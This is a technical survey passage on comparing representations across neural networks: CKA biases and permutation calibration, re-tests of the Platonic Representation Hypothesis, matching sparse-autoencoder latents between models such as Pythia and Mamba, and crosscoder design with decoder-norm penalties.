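Here K and L are the centred similarity tables, and each product is an average over pairs of inputs. This quantity does have an unbiased estimator, even when researchers have recorded only a sample of the neurons, as in a brain. Its variance is at most proportional to CKD² × ε + ε², where ε = 1/M + 1/N₁ + 1/N₂, M is the number of inputs, and N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of neurons. The dimension of the input space does not appear in this bound, so a comparison on natural images need not require far more inputs than one on simple patterns.

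Xiong and colleagues do not argue that the distance is better than CKA in general. Its drawback for questions about universality is that, unlike CKA, it depends on the overall size of the activations, so a copy of model A with every activation doubled is far from the original.

### The best of many layers

Researchers who don't know which layers of two models correspond often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. A 24-layer model and a 32-layer model have 768 such pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores is likely to be well above the average one. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected maximum is at most

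μ + Cσ√(log M)

where M is the number of pairs, μ and σ describe the average and spread of the chance scores, and C is a constant. The logarithm makes this grow slowly, and it grows more slowly still in real networks, where neighbouring layers are alike. In simulated models with no relationship to each other, the highest CKA nevertheless rose as the researchers increased the number of layers from 2 to 128.

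The calibration has to repeat the whole procedure, including taking the maximum. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum still favoured the pair that benefited most from chance. For each shuffle, the researchers reorder the inputs in the same way for every layer of model B, recalculate the scores for all layer pairs and keep the highest. They set the threshold τ from these maxima.

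### Re-testing the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on one statistical model of reality. This is the best-known claim that these biases could affect. Under this hypothesis, a language model trained only on captions and an image model trained only on photographs should represent the same scenes more similarly as they become more capable. Some critics object to the idea itself. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that a probability distribution over events in the world is not a representation, so representations cannot converge to it.

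Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) note in *Back into Plato's Cave* that Huh and colleagues found only a weak trend with CKA. Huh and colleagues proposed a different measure, mutual nearest-neighbour agreement. For each input, it lists the *k* most similar other inputs in each model. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. For *n* inputs, the score expected by chance is *k* / (*n* − 1), which does not depend on width. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, it is about 0.01.

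Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They paired 12 language models with 17 image models, which makes 204 pairs, and took the highest score over all layers for each. They then asked how strongly the scores correlated with the capability of the language model, before and after calibration:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
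| RBF CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity (48 pairs only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour agreement, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Nearest-neighbour agreement, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis holds that models converge on shared neighbourhoods, meaning which inputs are close to which, but not on a shared global geometry. Even within a neighbourhood, the models did not agree on distances. With a very narrow RBF kernel, which depends on exact distances between close neighbours, raw CKA was close to 1, but calibrated CKA was about zero.

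All 204 pairs scored significantly above chance on both CKA and nearest-neighbour agreement, so image and language models do share some global geometry. Calibration weakened only the evidence that they share more of it as they improve. The correlation of 0.45 is still above zero, but it is hard to interpret with only 12 language models. Gröger and colleagues say they report whether calibrated evidence is present and do not prove convergence, since no ground truth exists for how similar two representations are. They present their hypothesis as a refinement of the Platonic one, because models that shared a full geometry would also share neighbourhoods. They do not explain why only the neighbourhoods should converge.

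Debiased CKA has no width bias to remove, yet its scores had a clear trend before calibration and none afterwards. For this measure at least, the trend must have disappeared mostly because of how the calibration treats the maximum over layers.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that this step can erase a real trend. Layers differ in their effective number of dimensions, and so in their chance scores. The layer with the highest chance score can set the threshold, even if the observed maximum comes from a different one. In this invented example, each model has two layers, and only the first is really similar to the image model:

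| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1: score (chance score) | 0.40 (0.05) | 0.50 (0.05) |
| Layer 2: score (chance score) | 0.30 (0.30) | 0.45 (0.45) |
| Layer 1, calibrated alone | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Maximum, calibrated | 0.14 | 0.09 |

The real similarity increases with size, but the calibrated maximum falls because layer 2's chance score rises faster than layer 1's similarity. For the LLaMA-1 family, which has only four models, Shi and colleagues found that calibration changed a trend of 0.68 to −0.85, and they could predict the drop from each model's features alone. When they fixed the layer in advance, either halfway through the model or at its end, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. The calibrated maximum is still a valid test of whether two models are related, but it is a poor way to compare how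 closely different pairs are related.

Balestriero and LeCun (2026) defend the hypothesis with a proof in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*. Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) learn by predicting the representation of one part of an input from another part. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026) disputes a proof of this kind. None of the models in the 204 pairs is a JEPA, so such a proof would not settle what these measurements mean.

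### How fine the shared structure is

The re-test replaced CKA with nearest-neighbour agreement, which changed two things at once. The new measure uses only close pairs of inputs instead of all pairs, and it depends only on which inputs are closest, not on the numerical similarities between them. If model B stretched model A's large distances and shrank the small ones without changing their order, every list of neighbours would stay the same, but CKA could fall.

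*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate the two with a score that covers the whole dataset but ignores exact distances. The score is based on each model's minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that connects all n inputs with the smallest total length, and it measures the share of links that two models' trees have in common. On the same 204 pairs, this score stayed significant after calibration and generally increased with model size. It also ranked the pairs in almost the same order as nearest-neighbour agreement did, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

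They then added distances back. Each shared link or neighbour counted in full only if its length was the same in both models, after rescaling, and counted for

exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂| / τ)

otherwise. D₁ and D₂ are the two rescaled lengths, and τ is here a tolerance set by the researchers. When τ is 0.1, a pair of lengths that differ by 10% counts for 0.39. At that setting, the average calibrated score fell to 39% of its original value for neighbours and 35% for trees. When τ was 0.01, both fell to about 6%. Some decline is inevitable, because a smaller τ penalises every mismatch more. More tellingly, the increase with model size also flattened. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, and much less on how far apart they are.

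Their evidence is stronger for the local part than for the global part. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links make up about 88% of those shared by the image and language models' trees, so the spanning-tree score mostly measures nearest-neighbour agreement with *k* = 1. The models share more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this number grows with model size.

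Among 1,024 Wikipedia images, the ten nearest neighbours of a photograph of a car may include images that look nothing like it, because the collection has no better match. Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 images and captions as queries and searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. Agreement between the image model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million. Agreement between two models of the same modality stayed stable as the collection grew.

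When *k* was always 1% of the candidates, rather than a fixed number, agreement between images and text was stable too. This suggests that the original measurement captured coarse categories. Both models can find the cars, but the image model may then group them by pose, while the language model groups captions that name the same type of car. Stronger language models and more detailed captions did not close this gap. The upward trend with language-model capability was also much weaker with a million candidates, and it levelled off for recent models even in the original set-up.

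Koepke and colleagues therefore doubt that the re-test found local agreement surviving and global agreement vanishing. They argue that with about 1,000 inputs, ten neighbours already cover a coarse category, so both measures describe the same broad overlap. Shi and colleagues agree that the measure becomes finer as the collection grows, because a fixed number of neighbours covers shorter distances. They conclude that the fall from 0.135 to 0.008 is at least partly due to a change in what is being measured. The two groups' measurements are compatible. An agreement of 0.008 is far above chance for 15 million candidates, but the representations are not identical, since identical ones would agree at every scale.

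The absolute level matters as much as the trend. A score of 0.135 means the two models share, on average, between one and two of each input's ten nearest neighbours. This supports the claim that image and language models both distinguish broad kinds of things, but gives no evidence that they share detailed features within each kind.

### Whether the score tracks what a model does

A calibrated score can exceed chance and still reflect something that has no effect on either model's behaviour. *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) therefore tests whether similarity measures are sensitive and specific. A measure is sensitive if it responds to changes in a representation that affect what the model can do, and specific if it doesn't respond to other changes. The earlier finding that small principal components barely affect CKA suggests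 that CKA has poor sensitivity, at least if some of those components affect a model's answers.

CKA can also lack specificity. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari and colleagues (2022) changed the score by moving a subset of the points in a representation. Murphy and colleagues summarise this line of work as showing that one can push CKA to almost any value without changing how the network behaves.

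An invented example shows how little it takes. Model A represents 10,000 inputs along 100 uncorrelated directions, each with a variance of 1, so a typical activation vector has a length of about 10. Model B is an exact copy, except that it moves 100 randomly chosen inputs a distance of 100 along a new direction that its next layer ignores. The two models give identical outputs for every input. But the new direction has a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 × 100² = 99, which dwarfs the others, and

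CKA ≈ 100 / (√100 × √(100 + 99²)) ≈ 0.10

The same shift can make unrelated models look alike. Suppose A and B have no directions in common, but both move the same 100 inputs along a new direction. The numerator of CKA is 99² and the denominator is 100 + 99², so the score is 0.99. In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) found that this happens in real networks, and traced the blocks of similar layers from their earlier study to a small number of inputs with dominant activations.

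Calibration helps with neither problem. In the second example, after shuffling, the 100 inputs that A moved no longer line up with the 100 that B moved, so the shuffled scores are close to zero and the calibrated score is still 0.99. The test correctly detects that both models represent the same 100 inputs as unusual, but it doesn't measure whether they agree on the other 9,900. In the first example, the shuffled scores are also close to zero, so the calibrated score stays at about 0.10.

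Debiased CKA would help only if both models had moved a single input. The effect of that input would lie entirely on the diagonal of each similarity table, so debiasing would remove it. With 100 shifted inputs, the similarities between those inputs lie off the diagonal and remain. Leaving out the inputs with the largest activations and recalculating the score is a more reliable check. Without the 100 shifted inputs, the identical models' score rises from 0.10 to 1, and the unrelated models' score falls from 0.99 to 0.01.

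## Matching features learned separately in each model

A similarity score for two whole representations cannot show which features they share. Researchers have to compare individual units to test the firing claim, that a unit in one model responds to the same inputs as a unit in the other. Li and colleagues did this for image classifiers, and Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) did it for language models in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. According to *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024), the language model study found that only 1% to 5% of neurons were universal across transformers trained from different random starting points.

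That share may be low because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Later studies therefore match SAE latents instead. They train one SAE on each model and look for pairs of latents that fire together. This is called post-hoc matching because both dictionaries are finished before the comparison starts. SAEs also provide comparable units when the neurons of two architectures do not correspond. The language model Mamba, for example, carries a fixed-size summary of the text forward, whereas a transformer accesses earlier tokens directly. When Wang and colleagues compared individual neurons in Mamba and a transformer, they found almost no similarity.

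### From two dictionaries to a score

The procedure has five steps:

1. Train one SAE on a layer of model A and another on a layer of model B.
2. Run both models on the same text and record the activation of every latent at every token.
3. Correlate each latent in A with each latent in B.
4. For each latent in A, keep the latent in B with the highest correlation.
5. Discard weak or suspect pairs, then average the remaining correlations or calculate some other score for the matched sets.

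If aₜ and bₜ are the activations of two latents at token *t*, and ā and b̄ are their averages, the correlation is

r = Σₜ (aₜ − ā)(bₜ − b̄) / √(Σₜ (aₜ − ā)² × Σₜ (bₜ − b̄)²)

Matching latents by their activations doesn't use their decoder directions, so the two models can have different widths. But the tokens have to line up between the models, so researchers usually choose models with the same tokenizer.

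Step 4 allows many-to-one matches, in which several latents in A have the same partner in B. Suppose each dictionary has two latents, with these correlations:

| | B₁ | B₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| A₂ | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Four ways of matching latents give different average correlations from the same table. Matching each latent in A to the one in B it correlates with best pairs both with B₁, for an average of 0.80. Matching from B to A pairs both with A₁, for an average of 0.85. The Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one assignment with the highest total correlation, pairs A₁ with B₂ and A₂ with B₁, for an average of 0.75. Keeping only the better of the two pairs that share B₁ gives 0.90.

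Filtering can change the score much more. If a fifth of A's latents have a partner that correlates at 0.9 and the best match for each of the rest correlates at only 0.1, the average is 0.26. Discarding every pair below 0.5 raises it to 0.9. That higher score leaves out 80% of the dictionary, so a filtered score means little without the share of latents that survived.

### How matched latents are arranged

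Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, combined matching with the whole-representation scores from earlier sections. They hypothesised that even if SAEs find different latents in different models, the latents are arranged similarly. They matched latents by correlating their activations, then put the decoder vectors of A's latents into the rows of one table and their partners' vectors into the same rows of another, so each row is a latent instead of an input. They compared the tables with SVCCA and with representational similarity analysis (RSA), which here correlates the distances between rows. Because the latents were paired by their activations, scoring the pairs by their decoder vectors is not circular.

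They compared models within the Pythia, Gemma and Llama families, mostly on 22,500 to 30,000 tokens of web text. They removed four kinds of pair:

- pairs with a correlation below 0.1
- many-to-one pairs
- pairs with no word in common among the five tokens that activate each latent most
- pairs in which those tokens included punctuation, spaces, line breaks or padding

Typically about 20% of pairs survived. For layer 3 of Pythia-70M and layer 5 of Pythia-160M, this left 4,796 of 32,768 latents, or 15%.

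Between layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70 and the RSA score was 0.195. Pairing the same latents at random gave 0.009 and 0.0004. Nearly all pairs of layers scored significantly above random pairing, except those involving a model's first layer, and the middle layers scored highest. SVCCA ignores most linear distortions, while RSA depends on the distances between latents. The gap between the two scores therefore suggests that a linear map can carry much of one model's arrangement of latents onto the other's, but that latents close together in one model are often not close together in the other.

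The filters raised some of these scores substantially. For layer 2 of Pythia-70M and layer 3 of Pythia-160M, removing many-to-one pairs raised SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35. In a separate test on two SAEs for one small model trained on children's stories, removing latents that fire on full stops and padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94. Removing latents for randomly chosen tokens left it at 0.73, so the improvement did not come from having fewer latents. Lan and colleagues suggest that punctuation latents produce false matches. For example, a latent that fires on exclamation marks in sentences containing a name may be matched with one that fires on exclamation marks in sentences about eating. This is a good reason to remove such pairs, but the high scores then describe only a selected minority of each dictionary.

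### A transformer and a state space model

To test how much difference architecture makes, Wang and colleagues compared Pythia-160M, a 12-layer transformer, with a 24-layer Mamba model of 130 million parameters. The two models share a tokenizer and a training dataset. The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 latents at each layer of both models and recorded activations on a million tokens. For each Pythia latent, they searched all of Mamba's layers for the most correlated latent, and they let several Pythia latents match the same Mamba latent.

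They then repeated the search with two easier comparisons. One used a second Pythia model with different starting weights and a different order of training data. The other used the same Pythia model but with SAEs trained from a different random seed.

| Pythia's latents compared with | Mean best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.74 |
| Pythia trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| The same Pythia model, with new SAEs | 0.81 |

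Of the 0.26 gap between the average of 0.74 and a perfect match, 0.19 appears even when the model is the same and only the SAEs differ. Changing the architecture lowers the average by only 0.02 more than retraining the same architecture does. This is reasonable evidence that a transformer and a Mamba model of similar size, trained on the same data, have latents that fire alike to nearly the same degree as those of two transformers. The comparison slightly favours Mamba because its 24 layers offer about 590,000 candidate matches, twice as many as a second Pythia model does.

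The matches also followed the order of the layers. A latent in layer *l* of Pythia usually matched one near layer 2*l* of Mamba, at the same relative depth.

For one behaviour, induction, Wang and colleagues tested causes as well as correlations. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, a language model that performs induction predicts "B". Transformers do this with one attention head that passes information from each token to the next and another that uses that information to find what followed "A" last time. To find Mamba's version, the researchers replaced selected activations with those from a text in which another token followed the first "A", then measured how much this weakened the prediction of "B". The largest effect came from layer 17, where a short convolution (a weighted sum over neighbouring tokens) merges information about "A" and "B". Mamba stores the result one token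 later than a transformer does, but otherwise appears to use the same algorithm. The comparison was qualitative and covered one circuit, not the thousands of matched latents.

### How much two dictionaries for one model differ

The score of 0.81 for a single model points to a general problem. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) showed that SAEs can learn substantially different latents even when only the random seed changes. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) measured this for individual latents in 96 SAEs trained on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 latents and was trained on the same billion tokens in the same order. The study counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own, meaning an angle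 of no more than about 46 degrees. These directions can be compared only because all the SAEs read from the same activation space.

On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. The researchers called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of them and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The proportions depended on how the SAE limits the number of active latents:

| SAE type | Mean active latents | Stable | Unstable | Variance explained |
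|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 81.0% | 0.3% | 0.833 |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 62.0% | 3.4% | 0.884 |
| TopK (only the *k* largest activations kept) | 64 | 52.2% | 9.8% | 0.892 |

The most reproducible type of sparse autoencoder also reconstructs the activations least accurately. Longer training did not eliminate the instability either, as about 8% of the TopK latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

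Unstable latents matter less than stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of each from the reconstruction, taking four times as many unstable latents to compensate for how rarely they fire. Removing stable latents still did far more damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Unstable latents also tended to respond to surface patterns. Their automatic descriptions mentioned substrings in 38.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% for stable latents.

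The unstable latents were concentrated in a smaller part of the activation space, and those of one SAE covered much the same part as those of another, so they were not pure noise. To show how this can happen, the researchers generated data from 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space and confined 20 of them to a single plane. New SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. An SAE can describe points in a plane with many sets of axes, and the random seed determines which it learns. Li and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about neurons. The simulation shows that this mechanism can produce unstable latents, but not that it explains every unstable latent in a real model.

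The amount of training data also affects how many latents match. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. They matched latents with the Hungarian algorithm twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent counted as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities exceeded 0.7. For a TopK variant, the proportion of shared latents rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million, so good reconstruction does not imply that an SAE's latents are reproducible.

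Latents matched to each other in both assignments could still differ in meaning. In one pair with a mean similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the small-data latent responded to medical terms and its partner to mathematical expressions and code. These comparisons vary the data budget and were not designed to measure differences between seeds. Two of the three example pairs have the same index in both dictionaries, which suggests that the SAEs shared their starting weights. If so, SAEs with different starting weights might agree even less.

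In cross-model comparisons, Lan and colleagues found that fewer feature pairs survived their filters when the SAEs had less training. With public SAEs, some of them trained on about 8 billion tokens, 20% to 30% of pairs survived. With their own SAEs, trained on 100 million tokens, only 2% to 4% did. In a control experiment, they matched a trained Pythia-70M to a copy with random weights, and only 1% of pairs survived. The SAEs in this experiment came from the smaller training runs, so the 1% should be compared with 2% to 4%, not 20%. The scores of the surviving pairs distinguish the trained model from the random copy more clearly. Scores were very low for matches with the random copy, while two SAEs trained with different seeds on the same layer of the trained model averaged 0.376 on SVCCA.

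### Why a latent may have no partner

Even if two models represent exactly the same features, their dictionaries can divide those features differently. Feature splitting occurs when one dictionary has a single latent for something that another covers with several narrower ones. Suppose A has one French latent that fires on 1,000 tokens out of a very large number, while B has ten latents that each fire on a different 100 of them, for French recipes, French news and so on. If all activations are equally strong, the correlation between A's latent and any one of B's is

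r ≈ 100 / √(1,000 × 100) ≈ 0.32

B's ten latents add up exactly to A's latent, but a threshold of 0.5 would classify French as a feature that only A has. If matching starts from B, all ten latents would have the same best match in A, so a one-to-one filter would discard most or all of them.

Absorption is harder to detect. It occurs when a latent for a general feature stops firing on certain inputs because more specific latents represent the feature instead. SAE training penalises each active latent, so when "bonjour" appears, a single "bonjour" latent that also writes the French direction incurs a smaller penalty than separate "bonjour" and French latents. If B's French latent doesn't fire on 300 of the 1,000 French tokens for this reason, its correlation with A's falls to √0.7, or about 0.84, and model B appears to treat those tokens as exceptions. More training data may not help, since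 Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on less data often had less absorption than the 500-million-token reference.

An unmatched latent is therefore weak evidence of a difference between models. A follow-up test is to predict A's latent from a weighted sum of several latents in B, much as Li and colleagues did with neurons. If that fails, a probe on B's original activations can test whether the information is there but missing from the dictionary. A successful probe would show only that the information can be read out, since B might contain it without representing it as a separate feature. Another approach is to train one dictionary on all the models together. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) did this and reported correlations 1.8 times as high as those from matching separate SAEs.

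### Matches that arise by chance

Matching can also find partners that do not exist. Suppose a latent in A and a latent in B each fire on 10 of a million tokens, always with the same strength, and have one of those tokens in common. Each fires with probability 10⁻⁵ and both fire with probability 10⁻⁶, so their correlation is

r = (10⁻⁶ − 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵) / (10⁻⁵ × (1 − 10⁻⁵)) ≈ 0.1

Suppose a latent in model A and 100,000 candidate latents in model B each activate on 10 tokens in a dataset of 1,000,000. If the latents are independent, the expected number of tokens that A's latent shares with any one candidate is 10 × 10 / 1,000,000, or 0.0001. About ten of the candidates will therefore share a token with it, so its best match will have a correlation of about 0.1 even if nothing in B is related to it. The correlation can be higher if the shared token is the one that activates both latents most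 strongly.

This is mainly a problem for latents that fire rarely. If every latent fires on 1,000 of the million tokens, two independent latents share one token on average, and even the best of 100,000 candidates will have a correlation below 0.01. With less text, more latents fire only a few times. A latent that fires on one token in 10,000 will fire about three times in the 30,000 tokens that Lan and colleagues used for Pythia. Among 32,768 independent candidates with the same firing rate, about ten would share one of those tokens, with a correlation of about 0.33. These pairs would pass a cut-off of 0.1, and the filter for shared top words might not remove them, because two latents that fire at the same position also fire on the same word.

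Chance matches are unlikely to explain the SVCCA scores, because latents matched by chance would have unrelated decoder vectors, which would tend to lower the score. Chance matches matter more when researchers count how many latents have a partner. The permutation method described earlier for CKA can also estimate the chance level here, by pairing each document in A with a different document in B and repeating the whole search, including the choice of the best match.

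Without such a null baseline, the choice of threshold can lead to almost any conclusion. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) matched 12,288 latents in Mamba with latents in Pythia-70M. They measured overlap as the number of tokens on which both latents fired, divided by the number on which at least one did. The best overlap for each Mamba latent ranged from 0.23 to 0.41. They classed everything above 0.35 as strongly aligned, which covered 99.98% of the latents, and concluded that the models' latent geometries are virtually identical. The result does not support this conclusion, because they took the threshold from the observed range and an overlap of 0.35 is weak evidence of a match. If two latents fire equally often and have an overlap of 0.35, each fires without the other on almost half of its tokens. Two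 unrelated latents that each fire on about 52% of all tokens would reach the same overlap by chance. The researchers acknowledge that their categories only describe their own data and that random pairs would provide a better standard.

### Latents tied to single words

Some matches are far above chance but still reveal little about what the models have learned. If two models use the same tokenizer, both receive the identity of each token as input, and a hand-written rule could detect any given token from that input. A latent that fires only on the token "Harvard" can therefore have a perfect match in the other model, even if neither model has learned anything about the university.

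Wang and colleagues found that more than 30% of Pythia's latents had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. Among the pairs they inspected, those with correlations close to 1 typically fired on individual tokens, such as particular words, prefixes, digits or punctuation marks. Pairs that responded to more complex patterns mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Two latents may respond to the same theme but most strongly to different examples of it, which lowers the correlation. Latents that GPT-4o rated as simpler also tended to have higher correlations, so ranking matches by correlation tends to put the least informative ones first.

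To cancel out the effect of complexity, Wang and colleagues took each Pythia latent's best correlation in Mamba and subtracted its best correlation in the second Pythia model. The difference was close to zero for more than 60% of latents. This is a fairer measure of the effect of changing the architecture, but it still counts single-word latents. A latent that correlates at 0.99 with a latent in both other models has a difference of zero just because those models process the same tokens. A stricter test would also correlate each latent with the occurrences of each token in the vocabulary, and count a cross-model match only if its correlation was higher than all of these.

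Single words also affect Lan and colleagues' comparison of concepts. They selected latents whose top tokens included words from a list, such as 49 words related to emotions, and compared how these latents were arranged in two Pythia models. The 24 emotion pairs scored 0.83 on SVCCA, compared with an average of 0.15 when they shuffled the pairs. Most of these latents fire on words such as "pain", "smile" and "free", so the set may represent vocabulary more than a general concept of emotion. The shared words explain why these latents were paired, but not why their decoder vectors are arranged similarly. Token identity alone is a doubtful explanation for that arrangement, because its effect should be strongest in the first layer, where Lan and colleagues found no significant similarity for the dictionaries as a whole.

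## How crosscoders learn one set of features for several models

Post-hoc matching pairs latents from two dictionaries that differ partly because of their random seeds. A crosscoder avoids this step by learning one dictionary for both models. Lindsey and colleagues, who introduced crosscoders, first trained one on all 18 layers of a single language model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder reached a lower loss, because it could use one latent for a feature that the SAEs had to learn again at each layer. At large scales, however, it needed about twice as much computation as the SAEs to reach a given loss.

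### One activation, two decoders

The same design can compare models if they read the same text. Let xᴬ and xᴮ be the activation vectors of models A and B at the same point in a text. The crosscoder computes

f = ReLU(Eᴬxᴬ + Eᴮxᴮ + c)

x̂ᴬ = bᴬ + f₁d₁ᴬ + f₂d₂ᴬ + …

x̂ᴮ = bᴮ + f₁d₁ᴮ + f₂d₂ᴮ + …

Each model has its own encoder matrix and decoder vectors, so the two models can have different widths, but they share a single list of activations, f. The crosscoder computes each latent's activation from the sum of the two models' encoder outputs, then multiplies it by one decoder vector to help reconstruct A and another to help reconstruct B. A third model would add one more term to the first line and one more reconstruction.

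Suppose that on French text, model A contributes 3 to a French latent and model B contributes 2, and the latent's offset in c is −1. Its activation is 4, so the crosscoder adds 4dᴬ to its reconstruction of A and 4dᴮ to its reconstruction of B. On a French surname in an English news story, A again contributes 3 but B contributes 0. The activation is 2, so the crosscoder adds 2dᴮ to its reconstruction of B, even though B's activations contain nothing French. Training can remove this error by lowering the offset to −3.5, so that the latent fires only when both models contribute, and by using a second latent for A's response to surnames.

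A crosscoder therefore assumes that two features fire alike rather than testing whether they do, and any differences appear as reconstruction errors or extra latents. A latent can also read from just one model. For example, it can detect French entirely from A's activations and still help reconstruct B's, as long as B's activations change in some consistent way when the text is French.

### Why the penalty adds up the decoder lengths

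Training minimises

‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖² + λ[f₁(‖d₁ᴬ‖ + ‖d₁ᴮ‖) + f₂(‖d₂ᴬ‖ + ‖d₂ᴮ‖) + …]

The last term is an L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to each activation. It also includes the lengths of the decoder vectors. As Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, the crosscoder could otherwise halve the penalty without changing the reconstructions, by halving every activation and doubling every decoder vector.

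A more obvious choice would be to join a latent's two decoder vectors end to end and use the length of the result, √(‖dᴬ‖² + ‖dᴮ‖²). The two versions charge these amounts per unit of activation:

| Decoder lengths in A and B | Sum of lengths | Joint length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.005 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1.41 |

With the joint length, a latent that already writes to A can also write weakly to B with almost no added penalty. Even a tiny improvement in the reconstruction of B outweighs that penalty, so training puts little pressure on decoder vectors to shrink to zero. With the sum, writing to B adds as much penalty per unit of length as writing to A, so the loss is lower if a latent that barely helps reconstruct B doesn't write to it at all. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report that the sum produces latents exclusive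 to one model and the joint length doesn't.

Lindsey and colleagues also wanted to compare a crosscoder's loss with that of separate SAEs. If two SAEs each had a latent with a decoder vector of length 1, their total penalty would be 1 + 1 = 2. A crosscoder that merged the two latents would also have a penalty of 2 under the sum, but only 1.41 under the joint length, so merging alone would lower its loss. They note that the joint length gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active latents, and may be preferable when neither exclusive latents nor this comparison matters. The number of latents that look shared therefore depends on the penalty as well as on the models.

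Many later crosscoders use BatchTopK instead of an L1 penalty. In the version that Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, each latent gets the score

fᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

for each input. In a batch of *n* inputs, the crosscoder keeps the *nk* highest scores and sets all other activations to zero. An input uses *k* latents on average, but a complicated one can use more. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking.

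With BatchTopK, the loss contains no term that directly rewards short decoder vectors, so training is less likely to shrink a latent's decoder vector to zero for a model in which the latent is useful. Minder and colleagues adopted BatchTopK because the L1 penalty had made many latents look exclusive to one model when both models had the feature. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), a variant for models that differ only by narrow fine-tuning, uses BatchTopK for the same reason.

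### Reading exclusivity from decoder lengths

Since both models share each latent's activation, researchers look at the decoder vectors to see whether a latent belongs to one model or both. The relative decoder norm of latent *i* is

Rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

A value near 0.5 means the latent writes about equally strongly to both models. A value near 1 means it writes almost only to A, and a value near 0 means it writes almost only to B.

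Papers differ in how close to 0 or 1 a latent's score must be for the latent to count as exclusive to one model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues use cut-offs of 0.05 and 0.95, so the shorter decoder vector can be at most about 5% as long as the other. Minder and colleagues divide the difference in lengths by the longer length and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. Their cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.9 allow the shorter vector to be up to 20% as long. A latent whose vector in one model is 15% as long as in the other is therefore exclusive by Minder and colleagues' cut-offs but not by those of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues.

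The relative norm also depends on how large each model's activations are overall. If B's activations are twice as large as A's throughout, a feature that matters equally to both has a relative norm of about 0.33. Minder and colleagues saw a smaller shift of this kind because their chat model had larger activations than its base model. Rescaling both models' activations to a similar size before training reduces the problem.

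The ratio does not depend on direction. A latent with a relative norm of 0.5 can write along the same direction in both models, perpendicular directions or opposite ones. Lindsey and colleagues contrast this with earlier work that treated a feature as the same in two layers only if it kept the same direction. In their 18-layer crosscoder, most latents' directions were more stable across layers than chance would predict, but still drifted considerably, even between layers where the latent remained strong.

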